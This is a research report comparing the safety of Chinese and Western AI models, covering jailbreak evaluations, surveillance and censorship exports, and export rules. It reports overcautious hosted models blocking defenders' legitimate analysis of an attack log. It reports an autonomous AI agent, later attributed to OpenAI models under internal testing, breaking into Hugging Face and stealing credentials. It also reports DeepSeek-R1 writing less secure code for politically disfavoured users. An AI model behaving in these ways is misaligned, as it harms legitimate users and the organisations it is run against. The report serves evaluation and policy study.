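A model's released weights include its refusal training, but AISI says that this training is often easy to reverse. CAISI similarly warns that its results for GLM-5.2 are a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because it tried to misuse the model only through prompts and never tested a copy with the refusals removed. GLM-5.2's resistance to public jailbreaks is useful information for a bank that plans to run the model unmodified, but much weaker evidence of what a skilled criminal could get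 out of it.

Whoever runs an open-weight model can restore some protection by adding a filter. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A hospital could use a filter like this with a Chinese model.

Hosting a model doesn't make it safe if the host neglects safety controls. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro through the company's own API in May 2026, Struppek and colleagues found that a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, V3.2, still worked every time without any changes. DeepSeek could have blocked this publicly known attack on its own service, even though it couldn't have fixed the copies people had already downloaded.

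### Four combinations of country and release

Testers would need to try the same attacks on hosted and open-weight models from both China and the West to separate the effect of the country from the effect of open release. No evaluation in the table below covers all four combinations, so the results come from different testers, attacks and dates. SaferAI and FAR.AI tested Claude, Grok and Gemini, and The Next Web reported the results.

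| | Hosted by the developer | Open weights without added filters |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) refused every direct request, but jailbreaks worked 98–100% of the time | DeepSeek R1-0528 (September 2025) complied with 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak; GLM-5.2 (July 2026) refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to build exploits |
| **Western** | Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish its test; FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | gpt-oss (September 2025) was one of four American models that together complied with 8% of malicious requests under a jailbreak |

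The result for gpt-oss is the most useful for separating the two explanations. OpenAI published the model's weights in August 2025, and CAISI included it in the same evaluation as DeepSeek's R1-0528. If open release by itself made models easy to jailbreak, gpt-oss should have done about as badly as R1-0528.

NIST's summary gives the 8% for the American models as a group, not for gpt-oss alone, but simple arithmetic sets a limit. Suppose that the figure is an average over all four models and that CAISI gave each the same number of requests. Even if the other three refused everything, gpt-oss could have complied with at most 4 × 8% = 32% of its requests, about a third of R1-0528's rate. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the American models between 5% and 12%, which would make the gap much wider. (The article also says that CAISI ran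 the models from local weights. That can't be right for GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights aren't public, but it is plausible for gpt-oss and the DeepSeek models.)

The two open-weight models were also about equally capable. On an index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, R1-0528 scores 142.2 and the larger version of gpt-oss scores 140.8. The models came out less than three months apart. Since they are similar in form of release, capability and age, the most likely explanation for the gap is that OpenAI trained its model to refuse more reliably than DeepSeek did.

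gpt-oss is only one American model, tested more than a year ago, and OpenAI may have taken more care with it than another developer would. The result therefore doesn't show that American open-weight models in general are harder to jailbreak. CAISI's hijacking comparison doesn't answer the question either, because NIST describes the American models in it as "frontier" models, which may exclude gpt-oss. CAISI's safeguard tests of July 2026 compared Chinese open-weight models only with hosted American ones. Running the same tests on Amazon's Ergo and Mistral's Large 4, two recent Western open-weight models, would do more to answer the question than another comparison between GLM and Claude.

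The evidence on hosted Chinese models is nearly as thin, since it comes from one research group's tests of one model in one month. DeepSeek's early tests of its own models suggest that filters should help. Parameter's *DeepSeek flags safety bypass risks in open AI models* reports that DeepSeek found R1 "relatively unsafe" without extra risk controls and open models the most vulnerable to jailbreaks. FAR.AI's result suggests that DeepSeek still had no effective filters on its API in May 2026.

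Hosted Western models vary a great deal in how well they resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many different forbidden requests, in the xAI and Google models. American companies can therefore leave gaps too, although xAI and Google can at least patch theirs because they fully control their servers. We can't use this evidence to rank Grok or Gemini against V4 Pro, because a count of jailbreaks doesn't show how often attacks succeed.

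In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that the hacking test did not work. But these two models differ in country, developer and form of release. Comparisons between models that differ in fewer of these ways suggest that the developer has a large effect on refusals. GLM-5.2 resisted well-known jailbreaks much better than R1-0528, though both are Chinese and open-weight.

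### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, strict safeguards on American models hindered Hugging Face, an American company, while it was under attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers. The agent then stole login credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security alerts.

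The security team then had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the provider's safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. None of the stolen credentials in the log left the company.

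At first, Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, had done so (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

A safeguard that blocks attack code also blocks defenders who need to study it, and they may have no time to appeal during an attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026): "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Delangue has a commercial interest in saying so, because Hugging Face's business is built around open models. But other defenders have had the same trouble. Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still used Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate work.

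Krell worked around the problem with an older hosted American model, so the obstacle was the newer safeguards, which were too broad for this kind of work, and not hosting alone. One remedy is to check defenders' identities in advance and give them fewer restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, says academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access than those who study defence.

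Some commentators have drawn more from the case than it supports. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, Wei (2026), a former correspondent for Chinese state television, presents it as evidence that closed models aren't inherently safer. GLM-5.2 helped with the investigation, but Hugging Face's own monitoring had already found the intruder. The case also didn't test whether filters stop criminals, since the attack came from models that OpenAI was testing internally, not from a customer who had got past the filters. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

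GLM-5.2's Chinese origin had little to do with its usefulness. Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run on its own servers and that would read attack code, and an American model that met those needs would have worked just as well. Hugging Face probably chose a Chinese model because the best open-weight models were Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee, which sees the spread of these models as a threat, also found that the US has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want.

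We also can't infer from one successful investigation that open models help defenders more than attackers. Delangue argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't rebuild its defences that quickly.

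### Who runs the server, and what surrounds the model

Samm Sacks argues that who owns and operates the server matters more than who made the model, which fits how many customers use Chinese AI. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also runs Chinese models. An American cloud company that hosts GLM-5.3 can log requests, add filters and ban customers, much as Anthropic can with Claude. For those customers, the host's choices may matter more than Z.ai's.

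In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh, who leads technical AI policy research at Hugging Face, as saying that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model". That system includes what an agent has permission to do and whether it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can cause. Foerster similarly sees much of the danger in the software that turns a chatbot into an agent able to open files and run code.

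Concordia AI's shutdown tests support this view for operators who want the system to be safe. A ministry that gives an agent access to only one database also limits what a hijacker can steal, whichever country the model comes from.

Neither argument helps when a criminal runs the server. The only protections left are the model's refusals, if they still work, and the limits of its abilities.

### Would restricting American developers help?

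Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worries about leaving the most powerful AI systems to a few companies. He also argues that once capable models are freely available, limits on American developers won't keep similar abilities from malicious users elsewhere. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reached a similar conclusion in June about Anthropic's most restricted model. Uren inferred from a warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the US and four allies that the agencies no longer thought it possible to reserve such abilities for well-meaning users.

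Stoica's argument is strongest for models no better than those anyone can already download. If Washington forbade an American company to publish a model weaker than GLM-5.3, criminals could download GLM-5.3 instead. The argument is weaker for frontier models. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, anyone could have used its ability to write exploits about five months before GLM-5.3 matched it. Keeping the weights private delayed the spread of that ability but couldn't prevent it.

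Those who blame Chinese developers can object to separating country from openness, because publishing weights is a choice. Chinese labs publish models close to the frontier, while the leading American labs don't. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July, and cites independent measures that put K3 within one generation of the American frontier. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, then released them. The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic put on their most capable hacking models have no such end date.

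Moonshot released the weights of its flagship model, while OpenAI released those of a model well short of its best. OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before it launched GPT-5, which scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, about nine points higher than the larger gpt-oss model. Epoch's margins of error for the two models overlap slightly, but the gap is probably real. It is a little wider than the average gap of eight points between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026.

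This reply is correct about what happens when Chinese models spread. A country that adopts a Chinese open-weight model gets the effects of open release whether or not it wanted them, and so do criminals there. But that doesn't make open release a Chinese trait. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, says that open and closed development are engineering and distribution choices, "not national allegiances".

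Companies in both countries have switched between open and closed models. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's strongest advocates of closed models until Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Alibaba publishes the weights of most Qwen models but offers Qwen3-Max only as a hosted service. Meta's Llama models were once the leading open-weight models, but when Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it offered the model only as a hosted service.

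American companies also disagree about openness. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July, defends open weights by comparing them to the open-source software that supports most of the internet. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, voiced support for the letter, but that Anthropic's name was not on it.

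It is unclear how far Beijing directs the releases. The House committee calls them a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent on China. Sharma also sees a strategy, in which companies give away the weights and sell the technology around them. Stanford HAI finds that state support played a substantial role but wasn't the only reason for China's success with open models. Developers also wanted credibility abroad and faced pressure to match rivals who had published their weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that by July Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on open-weight models, which would be odd if open release were simply state policy.

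### How much time the lag gives defenders

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI calls this lag "preparation time", when defenders who can use the strongest closed models have a chance to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The estimates in the table come from CAISI, AISI, and the dated findings listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
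|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, open-weight and closed models | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, Chinese and American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, open-weight and closed models | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, open-weight and closed models | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, open-weight and closed models | 6–7 months |

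Epoch AI's October estimate is the most relevant to cyberattacks. It put GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at hacking, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Together with AISI's figures, this suggests that the lag in hacking ability didn't shrink much between July and October, though the two groups used different tests.

Other tests can give a longer lag. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *How far behind are open models* cites METR's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2. METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 58 minutes, which put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model about eight months older. But AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, so the real preparation time may be shorter than its estimate.

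A few months of early access can be valuable. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of vetted organisations in April 2026, and the group eventually grew to about 200. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and 271 flaws in an early version of Firefox, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Someone then has to write a fix for each flaw, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. For flaws found in late May, less than three months remained to do this before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

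The benefits also spread unevenly. Apple and Microsoft were in the group and could search their own code. A clinic in Nairobi has to wait for its suppliers to send fixes, and if it runs software that no longer gets updates, the lag gives it almost no protection.

For some attacks, the lag hardly matters. Open-source projects often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and the fix shows attackers where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim. In such cases, defenders have only as long as the update takes to reach users, however many months the model is behind the frontier.

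## Do Chinese exports carry surveillance and censorship abroad?

Chinese exports do carry surveillance and censorship abroad, though mostly to governments that were already looking for such tools. Chinese companies had sold public surveillance systems to at least 80 countries by 2019, and leaked files from 2025 show one company selling internet filters to four governments with long records of censorship. There is good evidence that autocracies buy this equipment when they face unrest, but less evidence that it makes them more repressive. Chinese language models carry a milder form of censorship in their weights, but retraining can largely remove it.

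### Cameras in 80 countries

China exported AI surveillance systems long before anyone exported a chatbot. In Huawei's version, which it calls a "safe city", cameras send footage to a control room, where software recognises faces and number plates and combines them with criminal records and other government databases.

*Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) identified these systems in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019, using company, government and press reports in four languages. The count excluded cities that had only bought Chinese cameras. Huawei claimed more than 700 cities in over 100 countries, but it had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

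In 2019, the political scientist Steven Feldstein built a broader index for the Carnegie Endowment, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*. He found Chinese suppliers in 63 countries, 36 of which had joined China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, according to Brink News' *Chinese Surveillance Technology Is Spreading Around the World*. Feldstein counted 47 countries with Chinese AI surveillance among the 65 studied by the non-profit Freedom House, which had counted 18 a year earlier. Much of the increase probably reflects a more thorough search, and even Feldstein's count may be too low. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, from the security-camera trade publication IPVM, argues that AI video surveillance was far more widely available than the index suggests.

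Both counts show where the technology has been supplied, not how the police use it. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), which compares Chinese and European AI ethics, quotes Feldstein's finding that 51% of advanced democracies had AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. Those figures don't show that democracies are more repressive.

Greitens also found that countries were more likely to adopt Chinese systems if they had high crime rates or were strategically important to China. Their level of democracy made little difference. A deal in the Philippines reflected both the government's wish to reduce crime and China's wish to be the supplier. During Xi Jinping's visit in November 2018, the interior ministry agreed to a network of 12,000 cameras with a target of cutting crime by 15%. A Chinese state bank was to lend 94% of the cost of about $400 million.

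### Who buys from China, and when

The most detailed trade data come from the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They began with the sources behind Feldstein's index, then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies named there and of 2,878 surveillance companies in a financial database. Software picked out possible deals, and people checked them. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, of which China made 250 and the US 215.

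By that count China's lead is small. To see whether it was unusual, Beraja and colleagues compared sales of surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products. After allowing for distance and the size of the economies, China was no more likely than other countries to export these other technologies. Its advantage in surveillance AI was 47 percentage points larger.

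The table shows the average number of deals per importing country, for the 100 largest economies.

| Supplier | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as the other group, largely from suppliers other than China. China's share of deals was about 9% among mature democracies and 26% among the rest. So China matters much more to autocracies and weak democracies, but even they made about three-quarters of their deals with someone else. (These are numbers of deals, not money. Beraja and colleagues know the price of only about 5% of them, and the typical Chinese contract in that group was about as large as the others.)

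Compared with its other advanced exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. That estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 2 to 42 points. American sales showed no such pattern.

This result and Greitens's finding that democracy hardly mattered can both be right, because the two studies asked different questions. Greitens asked whether a country had a Chinese system at all, and plenty of democracies do. Beraja and colleagues asked whether China's customers for surveillance differ from its customers for everything else.

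The timing of purchases is better evidence of motive. Using a database of 18 million news events, Beraja and colleagues measured protests and other unrest in each country and year. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, an autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China that year. Purchases didn't increase beforehand or in the two years afterwards. Mature democracies didn't respond to unrest this way, and purchases from the US didn't rise either. The estimates are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so they aren't strong evidence on their own.

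Sales of Chinese surveillance AI seem to follow the customer's need for control. Chinese arms sales also rose with unrest, while Chinese investment in construction didn't. If Beijing were pushing the technology on its clients, one would expect sales to follow aid, but countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy it.

On the supply side, Chinese police forces buy a lot of facial recognition, partly to suppress unrest, and give suppliers access to street-camera footage to train their systems on. In earlier work, the same economists found that companies that won these contracts became more likely to export. China's own demand for political control therefore helped to create an industry that can sell surveillance tools to other governments that want them.

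### Does the equipment make governments more repressive?

Any study that finds more repression among China's customers has to account for governments that had already decided to crush their opponents before they bought the technology. Such a government might buy cameras, jail journalists and rig an election. The cameras would arrive as democracy declined, but they needn't have caused the decline.

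Beraja and colleagues found that the quality of elections fell further in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. They interpret both the purchases and the decline as results of a move towards tighter control, and don't claim that one caused the other. Their comparison with American sales supports that interpretation. Countries that bought from the US in such years showed a decline of similar size, though with a larger margin of error. A similar decline would be unexpected if something particular to Chinese technology were the cause.

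They also report that only 1 of 21 heavy buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light buyers. This is suggestive at best, because a split at least this lopsided would occur about one time in nine even if the purchases had no effect.

Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* comes closer to measuring an effect. It covers Huawei's technology transfers to Africa, which received nearly half of the world total, and uses several statistical methods to separate the effects of the transfers from those of the kind of government that ordered them. In Africa's autocracies, the transfers led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns and targeted repression. In its democracies, they may have slightly reduced human rights abuses, though that result is less consistent.

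If Carter is right, equipment does change what an autocracy does, so the strongest version of the rival explanation fails. But the finding also counts against the simple claim that Chinese technology makes any government that installs it more repressive, because the same supplier's products had different effects under different governments. Feldstein had similarly told a US congressional commission that in Africa, Chinese tools go to both autocracies and democracies, which use them in different ways. The most plausible reading is that the technology makes governments more able to do what they already want to do. Still, no statistical method can fully rule out that governments planning a crackdown order the network first.

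Chinese suppliers sometimes do more than sell equipment. Huawei technicians helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, according to a 2019 Wall Street Journal investigation cited by Beraja and colleagues. China has also signed at least 205 police and security agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006, according to a count that the Strauss Center at the University of Texas publicised in June 2026. Such training and advice could spread practices that a customer hadn't thought of, which is a stronger influence than filling an order. We can't tell from the number of agreements how often that happens.

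In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on facial recognition and car-tracking systems. Nigeria alone spent over $470 million, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese companies supplied all 11 governments, which frequently used the systems against opposition politicians, peaceful dissidents and human rights activists. But the researchers set out to map Chinese systems, so finding them in every country doesn't show China's share of the market.

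No one yet knows whether the cameras reduce crime. Greitens wrote in 2020 that rigorous evidence on the effects of these systems outside China was "thin to nonexistent". Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the 2026 report, still reported no independent evidence that the systems work when interviewed for Global Issues' *African Governments Are Using “smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026).

### The Geedge leak

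Geedge Networks sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, the system China uses to censor the internet. This product has fewer innocent uses than a camera network. Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall, founded the company in 2018. In September 2025, activists published 572 gibibytes of files from Geedge and a related state laboratory. InterSecLab, a research group that analysed the files, found contracts with Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country it couldn't identify.

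The Myanmar files are the most detailed. Geedge's main product is a gateway that sits in an internet provider's data centre and inspects the traffic passing through. It can recognise and block more than 1,000 applications. It can decrypt some protected traffic, and where it can't, it records who is connecting to what. It can also locate a phone in real time from the mobile mast it is using. *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), by Justice For Myanmar, an activist group that investigates the military government's suppliers, traces this equipment to 26 data centres belonging to 13 companies. The equipment gives the government control over the connections of 33.4 million people. Geedge supplied a list of 55 applications to block first, including the messaging service Signal, and trained the officials who would block them.

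In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) tested what these countries actually block. They extracted 6.9 million website addresses from the leak and tried to reach each one 25 times from inside several countries. Pakistan blocked 113,796 of them and Myanmar 3,131. Pakistan also blocked about 1.9% of the world's million most popular sites, and Myanmar about 0.2%. The difference suggests that customers choose their own targets and don't simply import China's list. But the tests can't show whose equipment did the blocking, and Sheffey and colleagues warn that the leak contains few of the customers' own blocklists.

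Geedge's customers wanted to censor the internet before they met Geedge. Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, sixteen months before Geedge began its pilot there, and in the meantime got data from the country's existing phone companies. Leaked documents reported on by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK and summarised by Justice For Myanmar indicate that the Norwegian-owned operator Telenor handed over data on, or blocked, 1,300 customers after the coup.

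Geedge keeps adding to what its foreign customers' systems can do. It can test new features in China and then send them to those customers as software updates, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*. This is the clearest example of the lock-in that worries American policymakers, because a customer that bought the 2022 system may receive the 2026 version without making another decision.

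Little of what Geedge has installed abroad depends on advanced AI. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China’s Surveillance Moves Overseas*, found that the company's researchers wanted to change this. Internal minutes record discussions of using language models to combine people's movements, contacts and browsing, and to predict who might cause trouble. In 2024 the researchers complained of "GPU limitations" (a shortage of AI chips) and turned to older methods. Benson and Goldstein use the episode to argue for tighter American export controls, but acknowledge that the system's current abilities are unclear. The files are therefore better evidence of what Geedge wants to build than of what it has sold.

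### Canadian, German and Israeli suppliers

Pakistan is the best test of whether Chinese supply or local demand comes first, because it bought national firewall technology from a Canadian company before it bought any from a Chinese one. Amnesty International's *Mass surveillance and censorship machine* (2025) describes how Pakistan installed the firewall in 2018 with technology from the Canadian supplier, Sandvine. Sandvine pulled out in 2023, and the Chinese company Geedge replaced it. The new version also uses components from Niagara Networks of the US and Thales of France. A separate system, which the German company Utimaco supplied through an Emirati firm, lets the army and the intelligence service tap phones and can be used to spy on more than four million people at a time.

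The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says* reports that Niagara told Reuters it follows US export rules and doesn't know how customers use its products. Niagara's role is somewhat unclear, since Inkstick's *The US Tech Behind Pakistani Digital Surveillance* says its hardware was in the first firewall, not the second. Inkstick also reports that an American private equity firm had owned Sandvine since 2017. Amnesty International also wrote to the export control authorities in Germany and Canada, which acknowledged its letters but didn't answer its questions.

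Pakistan bought from a Canadian company, then a Chinese one, and from Germany throughout, so it is plainly not censoring because China taught it to. But Chinese supply still matters, because Pakistan could keep its firewall when the Canadian company left. We can't know whether it would have found another supplier without the Chinese company, Geedge.

Western companies are large suppliers elsewhere too. In Beraja and colleagues' data, Germany comes second in smart-city deals, with 124 to China's 158. Three of the 23 American companies have announced limits on such sales: IBM restricts them by type of government, Microsoft doesn't sell to police departments and Google doesn't sell to governments. These limits don't explain why American sales lean less towards autocracies than Chinese ones, because American sales already showed no such lean before the first limit, in 2018.

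Laskai's *How China is supplying surveillance technology and training around the world* lists Israel among the major suppliers of surveillance, alongside China, European countries, the US and Russia. Israeli companies are best known for spyware, which breaks into an individual's phone, and for tools that extract data from seized devices. These products can be more dangerous to a journalist than a street camera. In a 2023 inventory for the Carnegie Endowment, Feldstein and Brian Kot found that 74 governments had bought such products, 56 of them from companies based in Israel or connected to it.

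Other countries also sell repressive technology, but Beraja and colleagues found that China's surveillance exports lean more strongly towards autocracies and weak democracies than any other country's.

### Party lines in language models

Unlike a firewall, the political censorship trained into a Chinese language model doesn't need officials to run it, and it reaches users whose governments never asked for it. This makes it a better example of China exporting censorship than most surveillance camera deals, though a much less harmful one.

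CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, which also produced the 94% jailbreak figure, found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. As with CAISI's hijacking result, the ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. The White House had told CAISI to look for party talking points, and CAISI didn't test whether American models repeat US government talking points. Still, a biased choice of questions wouldn't by itself make DeepSeek's answers wrong.

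When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking later that year, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English. An English speaker in Nairobi may therefore see less censorship than a Chinese speaker in Kuala Lumpur.

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese propaganda, asks the models open-ended questions and reads the answers closely. Its researchers worry less about refusals, which users notice, than about fluent answers that present the party's view as neutral fact. They have found such answers even in versions of DeepSeek's models that companies outside China host or adapt. This method can show what the slant looks like but not how common it is, because the researchers choose a few questions on subjects where they expect to find it. Some of the slant may also come from the Chinese text in the models' training data rather than from a deliberate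 effort to instill it, and American models are trained on some of the same text.

In November 2025, CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that political details in a request could affect the security of the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote. It gave the model a set of programming tasks and varied the description of who the code was for. With no political detail, 19% of the code had serious security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the request mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

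CrowdStrike summarised this as an increase of "up to 50%", which is easy to misread. The share of flawed code rose by about eight percentage points, from roughly one answer in five to slightly more than one in four, and both rates should concern a buyer.

CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to treat certain subjects as bad may have made it behave worse in general when they come up. It did not claim that DeepSeek had sabotaged anyone. Results the company had given the Washington Post two months earlier fit this idea. Naming the Islamic State as the user raised the share of flawed control-system code from 22.8% to 42.1%, a larger increase than for Tibet, and hostility to the Islamic State is not specific to Beijing. The finding concerns only R1, from January 2025, and may not hold for DeepSeek's later models.

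### Running or retraining the weights abroad

DeepSeek's own app has two layers of censorship, one in a filter on the service and the other in the model's weights. The filter blocks or deletes some answers, sometimes while the user is reading them. Wired compared several ways of using R1 in early 2025 and found that the filter disappeared when someone else hosted the model, but much of the censorship in the weights remained. CrowdStrike also worked with the raw weights, so its results can't be due to a filter in China.

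Further training can remove much of the remaining censorship. Perplexity released a retrained version of R1 in February 2025. Its experts had listed about 300 subjects that China censors and built a training set of some 40,000 prompts around them. Perplexity reported that the new model answered questions on these subjects and still reasoned as well as the original.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller version of Perplexity's model in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. The uncompressed version showed no censorship, but a compressed copy began to refuse again. The retraining had apparently suppressed the old behaviour without removing it. This matters because people who run models on their own machines often compress them to save memory.

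Perplexity had also deliberately looked for censorship. Most developers who adapt a Chinese model want it to handle Thai, or insurance claims, and have no reason to spend money on its answers about Taiwan. Probably few of the more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives have had treatment like Perplexity's. This makes no difference to a company that uses Qwen to read receipts, but an education ministry that wants a history tutor should test the model for censorship first.

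### The National Intelligence Law

The other political worry about Chinese AI is that the Chinese government will read what foreigners type into it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep that work secret. Greitens writes that if a Chinese company can see a user's data, the law makes that data available to the government. The law also tells intelligence agencies to respect people's rights, but China has no independent courts where a foreign customer could enforce this.

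The existence of a legal power doesn't show that it has been used. Greitens found no public information on how often, if ever, the US had seen Chinese suppliers use hidden access to collect data abroad. US law can also compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad. The US process normally involves a judge, and the company can object in public. That is a real advantage, but it may not be enough for a foreign ministry that wants neither government to read its drafts.

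Chinese law can apply to prompts sent to DeepSeek's app or API, but not to those typed into a self-hosted copy, because DeepSeek never receives them. If an American or Indian company hosts the model, prompts are subject to that company's policies and its country's laws instead.

Self-hosting still carries some risk. A hijacked agent with internet access could send data out, and Chinese officials could in theory press a developer to hide a harmful behaviour in the weights before release. These are cybersecurity problems, and a customer can reduce them by restricting what the model can access. The only comparable defence for a customer of a hosted service is to keep secrets out of the prompts.

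For larger systems, keeping the server in the country doesn't guarantee that the data stays there. Geedge's firewalls are in its customers' own data centres, but *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (Global Voices, 2025) reports InterSecLab's finding that employees in China manage them remotely and that data on the customers' internet users reached students at a Chinese state laboratory. Benson and Goldstein, working from the same leak, write that the documents don't show China using backdoors to access data abroad. The two findings are compatible, because a supplier that logs in to maintain a system doesn't need a backdoor to reach its data.

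A ministry that installs Qwen should therefore ask who will administer it. If its own staff do, China can obtain little through the National Intelligence Law. If it pays a Chinese contractor to run the system from Hangzhou, it is in much the same position as Geedge's customers. When Malta planned a safe city with Huawei, the project's director promised that the company would neither operate the equipment nor have direct access to it, even for technical support. Greitens found no systematic public record of how many other contracts include such terms.

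## Do Chinese or American rules require exported AI to be safe?

No rule in force in China or the United States requires an AI model to pass a safety test before it goes abroad. China's main AI regulation covers only services for the public in mainland China. Its draft export catalogue of October 2026 would require licences for the largest models, but a company that publishes the weights would get its licence almost automatically. California requires the biggest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, wherever their customers are, but lets them decide what would stop a release. The main US federal schemes are voluntary.

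### Chinese rules for services in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and others that develop or use the technology without offering such services to the public there.

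China's rules can therefore apply to one use of a model and not another. When DeepSeek runs its chatbot for people in Chengdu, it must keep out forbidden content. Because the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. These requirements don't apply to a service offered only to people in Nairobi, or to weights that a company there downloads. Publishing weights isn't in itself a service to the Chinese public, but anyone in China who builds a public chatbot on them must meet the same requirements.

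The measures still affect exports indirectly. A developer that wants to sell in China has to train its model to satisfy Chinese censors, and it has little reason to make a second version for foreigners. Webster observes that Chinese models have "some degree of political discipline built into the weights". Chinese regulators check closely for political censorship and much less for refusals to help with weapons or hacking. This helps to explain why downloaded models keep the censorship but often lack strong refusals on those topics.

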